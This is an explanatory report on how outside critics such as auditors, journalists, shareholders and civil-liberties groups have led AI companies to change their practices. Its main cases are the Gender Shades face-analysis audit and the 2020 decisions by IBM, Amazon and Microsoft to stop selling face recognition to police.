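# How outside criticism has changed practices inside AI labs

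## How to tell whether criticism changed anything

AI labs are companies that develop AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic exist mainly to build them, while IBM, Microsoft and Amazon sell them as services along with many other products. Their outside critics include journalists, campaigners, users, regulators, former employees, people who sue them, and researchers who measure how often a product fails. Many of these critics want a company to change its practices, meaning what it builds, sells, tests, publishes or requires of its staff.

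It is hard to establish that a critic caused a lab to change its practices. Labs constantly revise their products for technical and commercial reasons, and they rarely publish the discussions behind a decision. When a revision follows a complaint, the complaint may have prompted it, or the lab may have already planned it.

### Why a company might listen

Few outside critics can order a lab to do anything, so they depend on people who have some influence over the company. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) lists nine such groups: managers, workers and investors inside the company, and business partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments outside it. Several of these groups often act at once. In 2018, for example, Google's managers withdrew the company from Project Maven,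 a US Department of Defense project to classify the content of drone video, after press coverage and protests by Google workers.

Researchers have measured the effect of threats to reputation fairly well, though mostly outside AI. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) describes a study of 300 large US companies between 1993 and 2009 by the management scholars Mary-Hunter McDonnell, Brayden King and Sarah Soule. About 22 percent of the 210 boycotts they observed ended with the company giving in. King argues that activists succeed by threatening a company's reputation, and that companies whose reputation is already weak feel the threat most. Boycotts with the most press coverage succeed most often, according to a summary of King's research by Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research. In the same summary, King suggested that companies might now do better to wait, because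 activists target so many of them that a boycott soon drops out of the news.

Customers can switch to a rival, which gives the rival a reason to fix a fault that has got a competitor into trouble. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* notes that investors can vote on shareholder resolutions, sell their holdings or sue. A resolution can have an effect even when it fails. In an example from Kellogg Insight, McDonald's shareholders rejected a 2011 proposal to replace foam cups, but within two years the company began using paper ones in its US stores.

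A company that expects a lawsuit may change a product to limit its liability before any judge rules. The threat of legal action can also make a company more willing to let outsiders audit it, because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, favourable evidence from an audit could help clear the company in court.

A company weighs criticism against what it would lose by giving way. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traced 43 disputes over AI systems, in government as well as business, and found that this calculation could matter as much as how serious or visible the complaint was. Four disputes ended within a year, including one over the chatbot Lee-Luda. In each, the harm was plain and the institution had an easy alternative. Protests by Google's staff did not end Project Nimbus, the company's work for the Israeli government, because the contract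 prevents Google from withdrawing its services. Pi, Lichner and colleagues chose well-documented cases for their variety, so the sample illustrates how disputes unfold but cannot show how often critics win.

### Four kinds of response

Companies under pressure respond in four ways, which differ in how much they constrain the company later. A statement is only words, such as an apology, a denial or a promise to investigate. A voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that no law enforces, also counts as a statement until the company acts on it. A repair changes or withdraws only the product that drew the complaint. A change of standing practice also covers future products, for instance a rule that no model goes on sale before a particular test. A binding obligation is one that someone outside the company can enforce, such as a court order, a settlement or a statute.

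*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) collects cases that fit each description. The startup Moodbeam, criticised for monitoring workers' emotions, defended its product and took no further action. FaceApp withdrew a "hot" filter that critics said reinforced racist beauty standards. Synthesia, which makes AI video, responded to a defamatory incident by restricting content creation to verified business customers and banning topics such as politics and race. The US Federal Trade Commission's case against Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal ended in a $5 billion fine and a 20-year consent order.

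The same researchers counted responses across 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of reported AI harms.

| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, ban, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the system's design or development | 112 | 11% |
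| Change of law or of an organisation's policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% |

One incident can appear in several rows. A language model did most of the coding and matched human coders on 87 percent of actions in a check sample. The repository relies mainly on news reports, so it would miss a change that a company made quietly. Even allowing for that, talk was far more common than action. The policy row also makes the companies look more responsive than they were, because they had a part in only 29 of those 79 changes. Governments led most of the rest.

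Official acknowledgements are rarer still. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the AI Incident Database, whose editors began in 2023 to tag responses in which a developer or operator publicly acknowledges an incident. Only 5.8 percent of new incidents had a tagged response, and only five of the tagged reports were proactive and official. In those five, the companies promised to learn from the incident but didn't explain what they would do differently. The 5.8 percent figure is so much lower than Xiao and colleagues' 51 percent largely because Xiao and colleagues counted any public comment, including a denial.

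Statements are still worth recording because some lead to changes in practice. Nike spent years denying responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories, then in 1999 adopted a code of conduct and began auditing the factories. King says in Kellogg Insight that when a company sets up a committee or annual report to fend off critics, it tends to bring in staff who share the critics' aims.

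### Five questions to ask of each case

How much of a change to credit to a critic depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Did the change follow the criticism closely? A short gap makes a connection more plausible. A long one does not rule it out, since retraining a model or rewriting a policy takes time.
2. Did the company cite the criticism? An acknowledgement is useful evidence, although a company may thank a critic for something it had already decided to do. Silence counts for less, because lawyers often advise against admitting a fault.
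3. Did companies that were not criticised change too? If so, the cause may lie in something that affected the whole industry.
4. What else was happening? A new law, a lawsuit, a rival's product or falling sales might explain the same decision.
5. Did the change last? A company can restore a withdrawn feature or drop a policy once attention has moved elsewhere.

Timing is the easiest kind of evidence to check and to misread. Suppose a newspaper shows in March that a lab's dictation software gets 20 percent of words wrong for Scottish speakers, and in May the lab releases a new version that gets 12 percent wrong. Over the same period, a rival that the newspaper never tested improves from 21 percent to 14, because both companies had bought the same new collection of recordings the year before. Seven of the lab's eight percentage points of improvement would probably have come anyway, which leaves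 about one to credit to the newspaper. But if the rival's engineers read the article and hurried their own release, the newspaper achieved more than this comparison suggests.

It can be hard to tell whether a change lasted, even when a court ordered it. One dispute that Pi and colleagues followed was over a formula Idaho used to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities. The claimants won a court-mandated replacement in 2017, but the state had still not fully carried it out in 2026.

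### Who carries out an audit

Many critics rest their case on an audit, a test of a system against some stated expectation. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the company. A company's own staff carry out a first-party audit. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after one such review found that it discriminated against women, as the press reported in 2018. A contractor carries out a second-party audit, as the consultancy ORCAA did for HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. A third-party auditor, such as the news organisation ProPublica, has no contract with the company. ProPublica analysed a score that Northpointe sold for predicting reoffending, and found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

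People in the field do not use these labels consistently. Pymetrics, another candidate-screening company, advertised a "third-party audit" that it had paid for and several of its employees had co-written. Many researchers objected in an open letter. The strict definition, with no contract and no payment, is better for studying outside criticism because a company that commissions an audit can decide what the auditor examines and how much the public hears.

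### What audits have led to

In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues tried to find out what audits achieve. They gathered 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, including both audits themselves and papers about auditing as a practice. They went through some conference proceedings by hand and searched titles in two large digital libraries for six terms, including "audit", "bias" and "fairness". In the larger library, they looked only at the first 500 results for the most common terms. They also picked non-academic examples from journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consultancies and companies' own published audit reports.

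They describe effects such as a recall, a redesign or a new company policy as "fairly uncommon". They give no success rate, and the effects of an academic audit often emerge only years after publication. Among audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5 percent of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" and 14 percent mentioned "accountability". These figures suggest that most of the academics set out to diagnose faults without pressing anyone to correct them, but the figures do not measure what companies did afterwards.

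Some audits did have clear results. Microsoft discontinued a dataset of celebrities' faces after a *Financial Times* investigation. Birhane and colleagues rate journalists' audits as the most effective, citing, for example, a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. The auditors who got results generally named a particular company or product and said what they wanted done. Findings also had more effect when the press, activists or regulators took them up, as with the Gender Shades audit of face-analysis products. Whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company, and before or after launch, seemed to matter less.

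The comparison between professions is weaker than it looks because the academic sample came from a broad search, while the journalism sample consisted of ProPublica and The Markup, two outlets that are prominent partly because their investigations have had consequences. A search of every newsroom's AI coverage would probably find many stories that changed nothing. The advice to name a target and make specific demands has more support, since the same pattern appears among campaigners and regulators, but it also comes from looking back at successes.

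A change that follows an audit may have other causes. After ORCAA's audit, HireVue announced that it would stop using facial analysis, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaigning nonprofit, had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission before the announcement. Critics also accused HireVue of misrepresenting what ORCAA had found. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) uses the term *audit-washing* for audits that give an impression of accountability without the substance.

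### Why outsiders need access and protection

An auditor who names a company also risks a legal fight with it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists several examples. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how it delivers advertisements. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the face-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society watchdogs. In the United States, companies could also use anti-hacking law against researchers who automatically collect data from websites.

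Other industries have dealt with these problems for longer. The researchers compared thirteen audit schemes, covering everything from company accounts to greenhouse gases and nursing homes, and all of them gave auditors some access to confidential information. Nursing-home inspectors, for example, can visit the premises and read clinical records. The researchers considered the lack of similar access in AI the field's most serious weakness. Companies object that access would expose trade secrets, but there are ways to prevent this. In the US government's tests of face recognition, companies run their own models through a special interface and don't have to hand them over.

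Access does little good if the auditor depends on the company. Arthur Andersen earned both consulting and audit fees from Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Congress afterwards created a public board to oversee auditors. A two-year randomised trial of environmental audits found that auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Surprise matters as well. A study of 205 English hospitals found that patients rated them cleaner during inspection periods.

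Raji and colleagues propose an oversight board for AI auditors, and accreditation open to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups as well as academics. Professional standards would define when auditors are protected from legal liability, and an auditor who sold a company's secrets could lose accreditation. They concede that their evidence from other industries is selective, and that one measure may depend on another, so access might help only if the auditor is also independent. They also want audits repeated after a product is on sale. It took recurring audits to reveal that Facebook was still discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

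## The Gender Shades audit of face-analysis products

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose software is called Face++. They almost never mislabelled lighter-skinned men but mislabelled between 21 and 35 percent of darker-skinned women. All three companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the results. A second test in August 2018 found smaller gaps in accuracy at all three, and large gaps at two companies that the first audit had not covered.

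Joy Buolamwini began the audit after software failed on her own face. As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, she was building an art installation that tracked people's head movements. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, the commercial software was unreliable on darker skin, so her team had to ask a lighter-skinned member to demonstrate the installation. She then submitted photographs of herself to other products. Several found no face, and the rest got her gender wrong.

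Her co-author, Timnit Gebru, did the research as a graduate student at Stanford but had joined Microsoft Research by the time they published. The audit was therefore strictly third-party when they carried it out, but one author worked for an audited company when it was published. Microsoft does not seem to have received gentler treatment as a result, since the paper named the company and reported its 20.8 percent error rate for darker-skinned women.

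### How the audit worked

The auditors first needed suitable photographs, because existing collections contained few darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 percent of the people in IJB-A, a US government test set designed to be geographically diverse, so a product could have failed on all of them and still scored above 95 percent.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a new dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa to represent darker skin and Iceland, Finland and Sweden to represent lighter skin, all countries with a high proportion of women in parliament. Politicians are public figures, and governments post their portraits under permissive licences. Most people in the portraits face the camera in good light, which makes the images easier for software to analyse. Error rates on ordinary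 snapshots would probably be higher.

The auditors then assigned each portrait a skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to assess the risk of sunburn and which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. Three people proposed labels, and a surgical dermatologist made the final decision. The auditors used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and skin type can vary widely within one category. They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so a label that was off by one type would usually leave the portrait in the same group. They assigned gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products offered only two.

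Combining skin type with gender gave four groups. Darker women made up 21.3 percent of the set, darker men 25.0 percent, lighter women 23.3 percent and lighter men 30.3 percent.

In April and May 2017, the auditors ran the portraits through the three products' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let any developer's software send in a photograph and receive an answer. Using the products as advertised reduced the legal risks that auditors often face and required no company's permission. Because the auditors saw only the answers, they could establish that a product failed on a group of people but could not inspect the training data to find out why.

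A group's error rate is the share of its faces that the product labelled wrongly. Buolamwini and Gebru describe it as one minus the "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of, say, "female" answers that are correct. But the totals in their results match the first definition, which the later re-audit also uses.

| Error rate, 2017 test | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
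|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker women accounted for about a fifth of the portraits but 61 to 72 percent of the mistakes. MIT News reported that two of the products had error rates of 46.5 and 46.8 percent for women with the darkest skin, type VI, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. A customer who saw only the last column might have missed this and thought the products good enough to use.

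The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained some of the difference. The auditors therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and showed both lighter- and darker-skinned members. The products still misclassified 24 to 36 percent of darker-skinned women, who accounted for all of Microsoft's errors in that subset.

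Skin colour itself may have had little to do with the accuracy gap, though the companies had the same fault to fix either way. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, a study from IBM's research division, digitally lightened the skin in 212 portraits of darker women. IBM's product corrected its answer on only five or nine of them, depending on the method. The product did much worse on darker women with short hair than on those with long hair, but other classifiers still showed the gap when the researchers cropped the hair out. The researchers concluded that the classifiers relied on the shape of lips, eyes and cheeks, and on makeup. Buolamwini and Gebru had already warned that darker skin might go along with facial features, or ways of presenting one's gender, that were rare in the training data.

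### A private warning before publication

The auditors released their results using a procedure similar to one in computer security. A researcher who finds a security flaw in a program first tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the finding along with the maker's response. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, call the equivalent for biased AI systems *coordinated bias disclosure*.

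On 19 December 2017, the auditors sent Microsoft, IBM and Megvii a version of their paper that left out the companies' names. (The MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* question-and-answer page gives the date as 22 December.) A *New York Times* article made the names public on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at an academic conference on 24 February. She also released a video and a website for people who would not read a technical paper.

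The companies had about seven weeks to prepare an answer, and they knew that it would appear beside their error rates. IBM promised in the *New York Times* article, which Business Standard (2018) reprinted, to release a new version that same month with a nearly tenfold improvement in accuracy on darker-skinned women. Microsoft replied that it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy and was investing in research on bias. Megvii had not replied by 6 February.

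### How much the new versions owed to the audit

IBM released its new version 66 days after the auditors sent out their results, on the day before Buolamwini's presentation. But Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that the work had taken eight or nine months and that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper". Nine months before the release, the auditors were still running their test. If Puri's account is right, the audit cannot have caused IBM's decision to rebuild the product.

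The audit did influence how IBM checked the result, and perhaps the timing of the release. Puri said the company had set out to address Buolamwini's questions directly, including her benchmark. In January 2018, within weeks of receiving the paper, IBM's researchers collected portraits from the same six parliaments to approximate the test set, as Muthukumar and colleagues describe.

The case for crediting the audit is stronger at Microsoft. The company released its new version after 189 days, on 26 June, a date confirmed in *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* (Corbett and Vanian, 2018). In its announcement, Microsoft acknowledged "recent concerns" about the same groups the audit had compared and linked to the Gender Shades project. It had expanded its training and test data, begun collecting more images with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier.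 The company's fairness researchers advised the product team. Some of this work may have begun before December, as Microsoft had suggested in February, but the announcement presented the result as a response to the criticism.

Megvii released its new version one day after Microsoft's. Raji and Buolamwini judged Megvii the least responsive of the three companies, but they looked only at English-language blogs and American media and could have missed a response in Chinese. Without a known acknowledgement from Megvii, the only evidence that the audit prompted its update is the timing and a comparison with companies the audit did not name.

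### The August 2018 re-audit

Raji and Buolamwini made that comparison on 21 August 2018, when they repeated the test on the three original products and added two more, from Amazon and from Kairos, a small face-recognition company. They had not shared the photographs with any of the companies. The gap in the table below is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

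| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Error on darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.52 | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.71 | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.37 | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 | 22.5% |

Microsoft and Megvii had almost closed their gaps. IBM had halved its own, and its overall error rate had fallen by nearly two-thirds, from 12.1 to about 4.4 percent. Because errors fell proportionally more for everyone else, darker women's share of IBM's errors rose from about 61 percent to roughly 80 percent.

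IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker women on its own version of the test, much lower than the 16.97 percent that Raji and Buolamwini measured. The difference comes from which answers each side counted. IBM's product returns a confidence score with each answer, and IBM counted only answers with a confidence above 99 percent. The auditors took whichever label had the higher score, however narrow the margin.

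Suppose, for example, that a product is confident about 60 of 100 faces, and that it misclassifies two of those and 15 of the other 40. Its error rate is 17 percent counting every answer and about 3 percent counting only the confident ones. The lower rate is accurate for a developer who discards every uncertain answer and can do without a result for those faces, but a developer who uses all the answers will see the higher rate. IBM's researchers, Muthukumar and colleagues, used the auditors' method on the version available that August and got almost the same result as the auditors, with 82.5 percent accuracy on darker women, an error rate of 17.5 percent.

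### What the comparison proves

Amazon and Kairos had gaps in August 2018 much like those of Microsoft, Megvii and IBM in May 2017. The data can't show whether those three companies would have improved if the auditors had not named them, because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon's gap could have been 31 points in both years, or it could have narrowed from 49 points without any public criticism, an improvement of about 18 points, as large as IBM's.

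The comparison is more useful for testing whether the gaps shrank because face analysis was improving across the industry, through better methods or new public collections of photographs, rather than because of the audit. Amazon and Kairos could have used those methods and photographs too, yet both still had large gaps in August 2018. General progress therefore seems a poor explanation for the near disappearance of the gaps at Microsoft and Megvii. It remains a reasonable explanation for IBM, whose remaining gap was only about six points smaller than that of Kairos and whose work had begun before the audit.

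Raji and Buolamwini also picked the two added companies deliberately, not at random. They chose Amazon because police forces were using its product, and Kairos because its chief executive had publicly discussed Gender Shades. Kairos had taken the criticism seriously, but its product still misclassified the gender of more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Either sympathy with the criticism was not enough to get the fault fixed, or a small company needed more than six months to fix it.

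In October 2019, after the re-audit had named Amazon, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested products on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. Amazon's gap in gender classification had fallen from 31.37 points to 0.50, and Microsoft's was 0.25. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.10 points. Amazon had disputed the re-audit but had since released a new version. The celebrity photographs differ from the parliamentary portraits, so the fall in Amazon's gap may not all be real improvement. Still, in both the re-audit and this test, the companies already named in an audit did far better than a company not yet named, and Amazon's gap was much smaller after it had been named.

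### Why naming rivals together may have helped

Raji and Buolamwini argue that the choice of targets made the audit more effective. Some earlier auditors had kept the companies anonymous, so no company had to answer for its results. Others had named only one company, which left customers unable to tell whether its competitors were any better. Gender Shades named three companies selling much the same service, so customers could compare them. Once one company promised to improve, as IBM did in the first newspaper article, the others risked losing business if they did nothing.

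The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because nobody has published an account of how the three companies made their decisions. Microsoft and Megvii released their new versions a day apart, too close for one to have prompted the other, though both may have been responding to IBM.

Earlier findings on gender suggest that publishing a fault is not enough to get it fixed. In 2015, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that nine gender classifiers were between 1.8 and 12.5 percentage points less accurate on women than on men. Two years later, Buolamwini and Gebru found differences of 8.1 to 20.6 points in the three commercial products. Compared with the NIST report, Gender Shades added skin type, a public campaign and prominent press coverage. Because these came together, their effects cannot be separated from the effect of naming several companies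 at once.

### Other photographs and other tasks

A company can also raise its score by tuning its product to the test, without improving the product much. The auditors kept their photographs private, but they explained in their paper how to assemble a similar set, and IBM's researchers did so. It is reassuring that Microsoft's gap stayed small on the celebrity test, which used quite different photographs. But celebrities are an imperfect check, because pictures of them are common in companies' training data.

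The same test showed that Microsoft's and Amazon's products still did not work equally well for everyone. When they estimated a person's age, the gaps between groups were about 29 points at both companies, and both products did worst on darker women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the task that the auditors tested. But age is also harder to judge than gender, and nobody had measured the age gaps before, so they may have been shrinking too.

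In 2019, NIST reported a similar problem in a different kind of software, face recognition, after studying 189 algorithms that covered most of the industry. One task was verification, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Depending on the algorithm, false positives, in which the software matches two different people, were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The rates were often highest for African American women. The study shows that a small error gap in guessing gender is a poor guide to the risk that software will mistake one person for another. It does not establish whether Microsoft, IBM and Megvii had failed to carry over what they learned from Gender Shades.

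### Diversity in Faces

The companies' main remedy was more varied training data. In 2018, IBM announced a large set of face images for research. *IBM Addresses AI Bias with Massive Image Archive* (Preimesberger, 2018) described the project as an answer to bias. The following year, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about 970,000 faces taken from a public collection of 100 million photographs on the sharing site Flickr (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019, *Diversity in Faces*). The researchers described each face with ten kinds of measurement, including the distances between features, symmetry, skin colour, and estimated age and gender.

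Merler and colleagues cited the Gender Shades finding as one reason they built the dataset. They chose the Flickr collection partly because many of its photographs carried Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse an image. But the photographer grants the licence, and the person pictured may not know about it. Raji and colleagues point out that neither the uploaders nor the people pictured had agreed to take part in a face-recognition dataset. They add that collecting photographs this way often burdens marginalised groups most, because developers seek out the faces that their earlier data lacked.

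The audit therefore contributed to a practice that the auditors opposed. Buolamwini had asked for more than accuracy. On the MIT Media Lab page, she warned that governments and marketers could abuse even flawless face analysis, and argued that citizens should decide whether their towns used it. IBM could improve its data without anyone's agreement, and doing so served its interest in selling a more accurate product.

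The audit's photographs were public portraits of politicians, but European data-protection law now covers many of them. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, has stopped distributing the original set for that reason, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. It planned to release the products' original outputs instead, so that researchers could still check the results.

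### The end of the audited products

Some critics thought companies should not sell gender classification at all, however accurate it became. Raji and colleagues argue that the software can reinforce stereotypes even when its answer is right, and that offering only two labels excludes non-binary people and can harm transgender people. The 2018 repairs made the software more accurate but did not address these objections.

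Two of the three named companies eventually gave up the products they had repaired. IBM left the face-recognition market in 2020, when several companies restricted sales to the police. Microsoft later announced that it would retire gender classification in 2023, along with features meant to infer emotion and age. This went much further than the 2018 update and also covered Microsoft's age estimates, which still showed a 29-point gap in 2019.

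## How companies stopped selling face recognition to the police

Between 8 and 11 June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced that it would not sell face-recognition software to police in the United States, at least temporarily. For two years, Amazon had refused to stop such sales despite demands from civil-liberties groups, AI researchers and some of its own employees and shareholders. The announcements came two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, whose death set off protests across the country.

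### The ACLU's test of Rekognition

Amazon sells face recognition through Rekognition, a service of its cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services. In May 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit advocacy group, released emails in which Amazon employees promoted the service to police. The ACLU had obtained them through freedom-of-information requests during a six-month investigation, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*. A coalition of groups was already demanding that Amazon stop selling the service to governments, citing privacy and racial justice. Neither the ACLU nor the Gender Shades auditors had yet tested Rekognition's accuracy.

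The ACLU ran its own test that July, at a cost of $12.33. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) explains that the organisation loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photos into Rekognition and then searched them for the face of every member of Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members with someone in the photos.

Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score and reports only those above a threshold, which the customer can change. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more correct ones. The ACLU kept Amazon's default of 80 percent. At that setting, only about one in every 480,000 comparisons produced a false match, but searching for 535 people among 25,000 photos takes more than 13 million comparisons. A police force with a larger database could expect more false matches.

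People of colour made up about 20 percent of Congress and nearly 40 percent of the false matches. Roughly one in ten members of colour were falsely matched, compared with one in 25 of the others. With only 28 false matches, the size of this difference is uncertain, and the software may not account for all of it. If the arrest photos included a high proportion of Black and Latino people, Black and Latino members would have had more lookalikes to be confused with. They would face the same problem in a real police database.

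Amazon objected to the 80 percent confidence threshold. A spokesperson said it was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that Amazon advised police to use at least 95 percent (Route Fifty, *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems*, 2018). AWS's head of AI then advised police to use 99 percent and to treat a match as only one piece of evidence (Wood, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, 2018). Amazon also repeated the search on a larger set of photos and reported no false matches.

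Amazon's objection was partly fair, since the ACLU had not used the 99 percent threshold that Amazon recommended for police. But police did not have to follow that recommendation. An officer who never changed the default would have got the ACLU's results, and one who found no match at 99 percent would have had a reason to lower the threshold. Amazon's figure of zero false matches also did not count the correct matches that the software misses at a strict setting.

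### Amazon's dispute with its auditors

The argument resumed in January 2019, when Raji and Buolamwini published the re-audit in which Rekognition misclassified the gender of 31 percent of darker-skinned women. Wood called the paper and an accompanying news article "misleading" in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

His main complaint was that the auditors had tested the wrong feature. They had measured face analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, whereas police use face recognition, which looks for the same person in different photos. Amazon built the two features with different technology and training data, so a poor score on one did not prove that the other was unreliable. But the ACLU had tested recognition, and the US government's study later in 2019 found large racial differences in recognition software across the industry.

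Wood also said that the auditors had used an old version of the software, because they ran their test in August 2018 and Amazon released a major update in November. The results were therefore out of date when they appeared, though police could buy the tested version at the time of the test. In October 2019, auditors found a much smaller gender-classification gap in Amazon's software. It is harder to credit the re-audit with this improvement because some of it may have come from the November update, which Amazon released after the ACLU's test but before the re-audit was public.

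Amazon had since tested the new version on 12,000 photos, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in how accurately it classified gender. Both results could be right, because Amazon and the auditors tested different versions of the software, and Amazon sorted people by ethnicity while the auditors sorted them by skin type. No neutral test was available to settle the matter. Wood said outsiders could not download Rekognition and test it as NIST, the US standards institute, tested other companies' software.

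The critics' next demand depended less on accuracy. In *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, Buolamwini (2019) replied that police and other customers could abuse Amazon's services "regardless of accuracy". Better software would make some abuses worse, such as police tracking people at a protest. A year later, Raji and colleagues, including Buolamwini, warned that well-meant audits can harm the people they are supposed to protect.

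On 3 April 2019, a group of AI researchers joined the dispute with an open letter calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police until there was legislation and oversight. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* counted 26 initial signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Others worked at Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The signatories accused Wood and Michael Punke, Amazon's vice president of global public policy, of misrepresenting the research, according to Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*. Anandkumar told Quartz that the letter's technical content had persuaded her to sign.

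### The shareholder votes

Amazon's shareholders were more willing to support a study of face recognition than a limit on its sale. In May 2019, 27.5 percent of votes supported a study of Rekognition's effects on civil rights and privacy, while 2.4 percent supported a ban on selling face recognition to government agencies (Dastin, 2019, *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote*).

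Shareholders voted again on 27 May 2020 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*). Two proposals for reports on how customers used, or might misuse, Amazon's technology each won about 32 percent of the vote. SOC Investment Group (2020) calculated that support was about 40 percent excluding shares held by company insiders. Both proposals failed by a wide margin, two days after Floyd's death and two weeks before Amazon halted police use of Rekognition.

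### Four days in June 2020

| Date | Company | What it stopped | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | IBM | Selling general-purpose face recognition and analysis to anyone | Support for existing clients; special-purpose systems |
| 10 June | Amazon | Police use of Rekognition, for one year | Searches for missing children and trafficking victims; no mention of federal agencies |
| 11 June | Microsoft | Sales to US police departments until a national law is in place | Federal agencies; police in other countries |

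IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced the company's exit in a letter to members of Congress, reprinted in the blog post *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*. Krishna named Floyd and two other Black people whose deaths had caused outrage, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor. He opposed using face recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and wrote that AI used by police should undergo bias tests that are "audited and reported".

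An IBM representative said that the decision had taken months and that customers already knew about it, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020).

In the two short paragraphs of *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon did not mention errors, audits, Floyd or the protests. The company wrote that Congress seemed ready to regulate face recognition and that a year might give it time to do so. Pisani (2020), in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, noted that Amazon did not explain why it had acted then.

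Microsoft had the least to give up. Its president, Brad Smith, said that it sold face recognition to no US police departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Smith had been calling for a law on the technology for two years and worried that less scrupulous companies would take over the market if responsible ones left.

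Six days after Microsoft's announcement, the ACLU released emails showing that the company had tried to sell face recognition to a federal police agency, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Between September 2017 and December 2018, Microsoft gave the DEA demonstrations and training, and the agency ran a pilot. As of November 2018 the DEA had not bought the product, partly because it had seen the FBI criticised over similar technology, according to the ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System*.

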